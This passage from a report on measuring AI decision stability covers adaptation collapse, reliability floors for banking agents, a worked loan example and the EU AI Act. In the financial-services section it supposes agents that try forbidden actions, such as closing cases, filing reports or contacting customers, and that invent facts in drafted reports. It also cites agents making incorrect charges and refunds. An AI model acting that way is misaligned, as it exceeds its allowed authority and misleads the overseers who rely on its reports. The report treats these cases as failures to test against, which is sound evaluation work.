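The same test applies to a stored memory, because the model receives a saved note as text in its context, as it does the supplied state. The main difference is that the note remains when a new conversation starts. The format of the notes may matter too. When Lee and Park replaced the facts, assumptions and emotions in the structured prompt with fields such as time, place and participants, the flip rate was 0.419. Their explanation is only tentative, but the result is a good reason to test a system with notes in the exact format it uses in practice.

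### How a self-updating system can collapse

Some systems adjust their parameters during use to cope with changing conditions, as a camera system trained on clear days might do in fog. This is called test-time adaptation, and it has to be done without the correct labels. A widely used method, Tent, changes the parameters after each batch of images to make the model more confident in its predictions. Other methods train the model on its predictions as if they were correct labels. If a prediction is wrong, both approaches reinforce the mistake.

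*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses this process with a simple model that sorts numbers into two groups. A similar system for claims might give each claim a suspicion score, with genuine claims averaging 0 and fraudulent ones averaging 10. It starts with these averages as the centres of its two labels and gives each claim the label with the nearer centre, so the cut-off starts at 5. After every batch, it moves each centre a little towards the average score of the claims it has just given that label.

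Suppose that 10% of the claims labelled genuine are fraudulent and have an average score of 10. The average for the label "genuine" is then 1 instead of 0. As the centre moves towards 1, the cut-off moves towards 5.5, so more fraudulent claims fall below it and are labelled genuine. These claims raise the centre further, and eventually the system may label every claim genuine.

Errors have to increase for this to happen. If D is the true distance between the two centres and d is the current distance from the moving centre to the fraudulent one, the "genuine" centre keeps moving in the wrong direction only while the share of errors among claims with that label exceeds

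1 − d/D.

Once the centre has reached 1, d is 9 and D is 10, so the share must exceed 10% to move it further. A steady error rate of 10% would therefore move the centre to 1, where it would stop. Hoang and colleagues set the error rate in this analysis, so they prove the conditions under which collapse occurs but don't prove that it always will. In a real system, the moving cut-off can cause the extra errors.

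In one experiment, a real image classifier processed the same series of damaged images 20 times. With an updating method called RoTTA, it made fewer errors than the original model on the first few passes, so RoTTA would have looked better in a one-pass test. Its error rate then rose above that of the original model, which had not updated. Since the conditions were the same on every pass, the change must have come from the updates.

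In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in most of the methods they tested. Their benchmark gradually replaces one kind of image damage with another over 7.5 million images. They choose the severities at each step so that a model that is not updated would stay about equally accurate throughout. A decline in accuracy therefore comes from the updates and not from harder images. The moral stress test does not separate these two kinds of cause. The table compares the results with those on an earlier benchmark one tenth as long. All figures are percentages of images that the classifier ResNet-50 labelled correctly.

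| Method | Shorter benchmark | Longer benchmark, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Image statistics recalculated for each batch | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb (full reset every 1,000 steps) | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA's results show why the length of the test matters. On the shorter benchmark it was far more accurate than the model without updates, but on the longer one it classified only about one image in a hundred correctly. EATA, which adds a penalty that keeps the parameters close to their original values, remained accurate. But when Press and colleagues used a vision transformer in place of ResNet-50, EATA scored 38.5%, below the 42.0% of the same model without updates. The method that recalculates its statistics for each batch, and so carries nothing over to the next, did not collapse.

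Press and colleagues' method, RDumb, restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, and it had the highest accuracy on both benchmarks. Resetting works because the damage is in the parameters. Hoang and colleagues also consider a full reset the only way to recover a model once it has collapsed. Neutral input would not help, because the model would keep learning from its own wrong labels.

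Later papers accept that resets prevent collapse but describe drawbacks. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) gives the example of a car that adapts to the night, resets during the day and has to adapt again the next night. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that a fixed schedule ignores whether the model is close to collapse. Their method resets only parts of the model, and only when the risk seems high. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy right after each of RDumb's resets. It also reports long-term degradation on other kinds of changed images, such as those in ImageNet-R and DomainNet, so the problem extends beyond artificial damage like noise and blur. All three papers propose rival methods, which is a motive to find fault with simple resets, but the drop after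 a reset matters to anyone who needs steady decisions.

These experiments all use image classifiers, and they provide little evidence about a language model whose parameters stay fixed. For a system that does update itself, the matched control is a frozen copy of the original that receives the same inputs. The tester should also save the updated system at intervals and run each saved version on the same ordinary cases, with updates switched off so that the measurement doesn't alter the system.

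Testers can miss a collapse if they measure only the flip rate, because a system that has come to classify every claim as genuine never flips. Hoang and colleagues define collapse as the point at which a model stops predicting some categories that still occur. Testers can watch for it without knowing the correct decisions by tracking the share of claims that receive each decision over time. If the system used to flag 5% of claims as fraudulent and now flags almost none, although the claims have not changed, its low flip rate is a symptom of collapse.

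## Judging whether a system is stable enough

A flip rate of 4% may be harmless in a system that recommends films and unacceptable in one that decides on loans. The people responsible for the decisions have to judge how much instability is tolerable, because measurements alone can't determine it. They should preferably set the limit before they see any results, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be just loose enough for the system they already prefer to pass.

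### Minimum results

Before the first run, evaluators should write down the lowest accuracy, the highest rate of disagreement between identical runs, and the largest effect from each stress that they would accept, as well as any failures they would not accept even once. They should also fix the number of cases and runs, so that nobody can stop the test when the results happen to look good.

The minimum stability required should depend partly on whether a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They suggest that organisations require minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent leaves its pilot phase, much as aircraft need certification. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.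 Testing alone could hardly confirm that rate, since it would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. For more ordinary decisions, an organisation can start from its present staff. If two loan officers disagree on 6% of the files they both read, 6% is a natural upper limit on inconsistency for a system that replaces them.

A system should pass only if the whole confidence interval is above the minimum. A score of 91% on 500 cases has a 95% interval of about 88.5% to 93.5%, so it does not show that the system meets a minimum of 90%. The same score on 5,000 cases does, because the interval is about 90.2% to 91.8%.

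### Separate floors in financial services

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document in which a bank states what one of its agents can do reliably. Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that sponsors the proposal. They see a gap in supervision because the US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

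A profile covers one deployed agent, including its model version, software, tools and access rights. It is a claim that the agent works reliably at a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated line of work, for listed types of action and under listed controls. The claim does not extend beyond those limits.

The bank sets minimum results, called floors, before the test runs. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance. In the paper's example, an agent reviews alerts about possible financial crime in retail accounts and recommends what to do. It fails a floor if it tries to close a case, make a regulatory filing or contact a customer, or if it invents a fact in a drafted report. It also has to recognise cases outside its remit and handle customer data properly.

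Hsu and colleagues keep the results separate. Rabanser and colleagues instead average several measures into an overall score, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. The profile also rates the quality of the evidence separately for each of the four parts of the claim. At level 1 the bank only compiles its own documents and settings, at level 2 it tests the agent, and at level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The headline level is the lowest level among the four parts.

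The proposal is a working draft from September 2026 and reports no test results. It also omits numbers that a tester would need. Both worked examples require the agent to recognise the limits of its remit "above the mandatory threshold" but do not give the threshold, and the proposal lists the number of repetitions as an open research question. When a floor allows no failures, the chance of passing depends heavily on the number of runs. An agent that attempts a forbidden action on 2% of runs has a 67% chance of passing a test of 20 runs, but only a 0.2% chance of passing one of 300. Without a required minimum, a bank could make the floor easier to pass by using fewer runs.

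### An invented example: two loan-referral systems

All the figures in this example are invented. A bank wants a system that reads loan applications and either approves them or refers them to a loan officer. It tests two candidates on 5,000 past applications for which its experts have agreed on the right decision. Each system processes every application twice in its original form and once at severity 3, with the scanned payslips blurred but still readable by a person. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

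| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first run | 91% (90.2 to 91.8) | 88% (87.1 to 88.9) |
| Disagreement between identical runs | 7% (6.3 to 7.7) | 2% (1.6 to 2.4) |
| Decisions at severity 3 that differ from the first run | 8% (7.2 to 8.8) | 4% (3.5 to 4.5) |
| Excess over identical runs, in points | 1 (−0.1 to 2.1) | 2 (1.3 to 2.7) |

System A changed 8% of its decisions under stress and System B changed 4%, but about seven of A's eight points are ordinary run-to-run variation, compared with about two of B's four. That leaves an excess of about one point for A and two for B. This difference is too small to be certain about, and subtracting ordinary variation can understate the effect of a stress, so the bank should also run the blurred applications a second time. It should report accuracy at severity 3 as well, because A's accuracy there could be anywhere from 83%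 to 99%, depending on how many of the changes are corrections.

If the bank had required at least 90% accuracy and at most 5% disagreement, neither system would have passed, because A is too inconsistent and B is not accurate enough. A combined score would hide these failures. The average of accuracy and agreement is 92% for A and 93% for B, so B appears to be the better choice.

The bank might now reconsider its minimums, but it would need to justify the change by the cost of the failures. For every 10,000 applications, B makes about 300 more errors than A (1,200 against 900, with an interval of roughly 170 to 430 for the difference). If all errors cost the same, A is better. But a wrongly approved loan might cost the bank £2,000, while an unnecessary referral might cost £40 of an officer's time. If 500 of A's errors and 300 of B's are wrong approvals, and the rest are unnecessary referrals,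 A's errors cost £1,016,000 and B's cost £636,000, so B is cheaper even though it makes more errors.

B also does better on unequal treatment. If 10,000 applicants each submitted the same papers twice, A would give about 700 of them two different answers, and B about 200. Let e be the weight given to an error and u the weight given to a decision that a second run would have changed. The weighted totals are 900e + 700u for A and 1,200e + 200u for B, so A is preferable only if u is less than 0.6e. Here u should reflect only the unfairness of an arbitrary decision, because e already accounts for errors. A bank may find it hard to put a number on this unfairness, but it can at least say whether it considers it more or less than 60% as bad as an error.

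### Whether voting can help

When there are only two possible decisions and two runs disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore accounts for 3.5 points of A's 9% error rate, and cases where both runs were wrong account for the other 5.5 points. For B, disagreement accounts for one point, and both runs were wrong in 11% of cases, so voting across runs can do little to reduce B's errors.

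How much A benefits from voting depends on how it handles the applications where its decision varies between runs. The table shows three possibilities, each with 91% accuracy and a 7% disagreement rate on single runs. All three assume that A decides each remaining application the same way every time.

| A's chance of being right on its unstable applications | Share of applications that are unstable | Accuracy of a five-run vote | Disagreement between two such votes |
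|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21.9% | 94.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 14.0% | 91.0% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 89.8% | 6.3% |

In the first row, voting makes A almost as consistent as B and much more accurate, so A would meet both minimums. In the second row, voting doesn't help, and in the third it reduces accuracy. Two runs per application are not enough to distinguish these cases, so the bank should first rerun the disputed applications, perhaps ten times each.

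The price of a run may then determine whether extra runs are worthwhile. At 2p a run, four extra runs for each of 10,000 applications cost £800. In the first row, this prevents about 310 errors, at under £3 each. If the system is an agent that costs £5 a run, the same improvement costs £200,000, or roughly £640 for each error prevented.

A cheaper arrangement is to run A twice on each application and send those with conflicting decisions to an officer. Of 10,000 applications, about 700 would go to an officer, and 550 of the other 9,300 (5.9%) would be decided wrongly. With B, 200 would go to an officer, and 1,100 of the other 9,800 (11.2%) would be decided wrongly. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning sign in A but a weak one in B.

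This works only if the officers check what they receive. Hsu and colleagues count human approval as a control only when the logs show that reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. They suggest measuring how many errors reviewers catch by adding deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they can do harm. Adding voting or a second run creates a new system, which the bank has to test against the same minimums, including at severity 3.

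### How results mislead

An unstable grader can make a stable system look erratic. If a language model grades the outputs and gives the wrong grade at random 3% of the time, a system that produces the same output every time will appear to switch between right and wrong in 5.8% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.03 × 0.97), close to A's 7%. Grading the same stored outputs twice, as Rane did, exposes this problem. A grader that repeats its mistakes would pass this check, so people should also grade a sample of the outputs. Rabanser and colleagues list their use of a language model to judge safety violations among their study's limitations.

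A wrong answer key makes a correct system appear to fail in the same way on every run. A typical sign of a wrong key is that several good systems agree on an answer it marks as wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench with those on the 26 with no known errors. On the 26, accuracy was considerably higher and the agents' stated confidence matched their success better, because a wrong key makes an agent that is right and confident look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. A wrong key also causes corrections to be scored as capitulations and capitulations as corrections, but it does not affect a flip rate that compares decisions with each other.

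Perfect agreement may come from a cache. Some services store a reply and return it when they receive the same request again, so a hundred apparent runs may contain only one decision. The signs are later replies that match the first word for word and arrive much faster. About a quarter of the texts changed in Rane's restarts, so a hundred identical texts need an explanation. Software designed for deterministic output can also produce them. If the system doesn't use such software, the tester should turn the cache off and repeat the test.

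A system that refers every loan application to an officer never flips, and its overall accuracy may not show the problem. If 88% of the test applications should go to an officer, the system is 88% accurate, the same as system B. Counting how often it makes each decision reveals the problem. So does measuring accuracy separately for applications that need an officer, where it would be 100%, and for the rest, where it would be 0%.

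Developers can also tune a system to the test, even without intending to cheat. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. If a team tries 20 versions of its instructions on 500 cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 88%, the best one will score nearly 91% on average by luck alone, assuming the versions make unrelated errors. A tuned system's score drops on new cases, so the tester should keep some cases and some rewordings away from the developers until the final test. Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time for comparing agents from different banks.

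Averages can hide unstable groups and rare but severe failures. If a tenth of the applicants are self-employed, and system A's runs disagree on 34% of their applications but only 4% of the others, the average is still 7%. A report should show the least stable groups and list the cases with the most disagreement. The tester should choose the groups in advance, because among fifty groups a few will look unstable by chance.

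Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, which ranges from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high), and subtract the result from one. An agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with low-severity violations on 4%. The counts at each severity, which they also report, are more informative. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and high-severity violations were rare.

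### After a change and between tests

Test results expire when the system changes. In the examples by Hsu and colleagues, a profile is valid for one month, or until a material change in the model, tools or controls if that comes sooner. In another example, a vendor's new model version suspends a payments agent's profile until the bank retests the agent. The draft does not settle which changes require a full test and which require only a partial one.

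A sensible minimum is to rerun a fixed set of cases after every change to the model, instructions or tools and compare the decisions one by one. If the old version is still available, rerunning it provides the matched control.

Between tests, the bank can run a random sample of live applications twice. A trained forecaster could cover every application. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained one to read a single run, including the model's written reasoning, and estimate the probability that another run would give the same answer. For training data, they ran the model ten times on each question and calculated, for each run, the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. The forecaster starts as a copy of the model with an added component that outputs the estimate. It needs only one pass over the existing text, which takes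 far less computation than generating thousands of new tokens.

Rank correlation measures how well the forecasts ordered the runs. It is 1 if the order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the right order. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster reached 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training, reached 0.22 and 0.27. The probability that Qwen3.5-2B assigned to its own final answer had a correlation of 0.21. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, another small model, the forecaster reached 0.57 with the reasoning text and 0.32 without it. Some commercial services hide most of a model's reasoning, which would make the method less useful for them.

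The forecaster was much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of question. Levy and colleagues trained it on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, then trained it on the third set for up to about 600 further steps.

| Third set | Rank correlation before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Checking factual claims (FEVEROUS) | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Logic puzzles (RuleTaker) | 0.01 | 0.44 |
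| Mathematical word problems (TreeCut) | 0.12 | 0.19 |

This is a serious limitation for monitoring, because a new type of payslip that confuses the loan system may also confuse the forecaster, which has never seen one either. The results also cover only two small open models, and a new version of a model would probably need a new forecaster. The forecast does not cover accuracy, so errors that system B makes on every run would receive a high forecast. For now, the method is best suited to choosing which applications to run a second time, alongside a random sample to check whether the forecasts are still right.

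### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses it covers. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so leaving the final decision to a loan officer does not exempt it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state the systems' accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to help achieve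 this. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them.

Article 15 sets no numerical minimum, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* page says the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. It is also unclear whether the article covers run-to-run consistency. On a narrow reading, a system whose accuracy stays at 91% for years performs consistently, even if 7% of its decisions would change on a second run. On a broader reading, the system must be resilient to such changes because they count as inconsistencies. The duty to declare results refers only to accuracy, so a buyer who wants to know the disagreement rate may have to ask for it.

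These requirements do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

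Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The standards on robustness and accuracy are both at an early stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on both accuracy (Part 4 of the series) and robustness (Part 5), and lists no draft of either. Both topics were previously covered in Part 2, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists as a standard on transparency. Work on quality management has gone faster, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government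 site, lists the standard, EN 18286:2026, as published. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard when the preceding consultation has a positive outcome.

The finished standards may still not tell a bank which tests to run. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. It also argues that the planned standards are too general to do this. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide to use until the standards are approved, though it still refers to the old combined Part 2. A lender preparing for December 2027 therefore has to choose its own tests and minimums, and should record its reasons.
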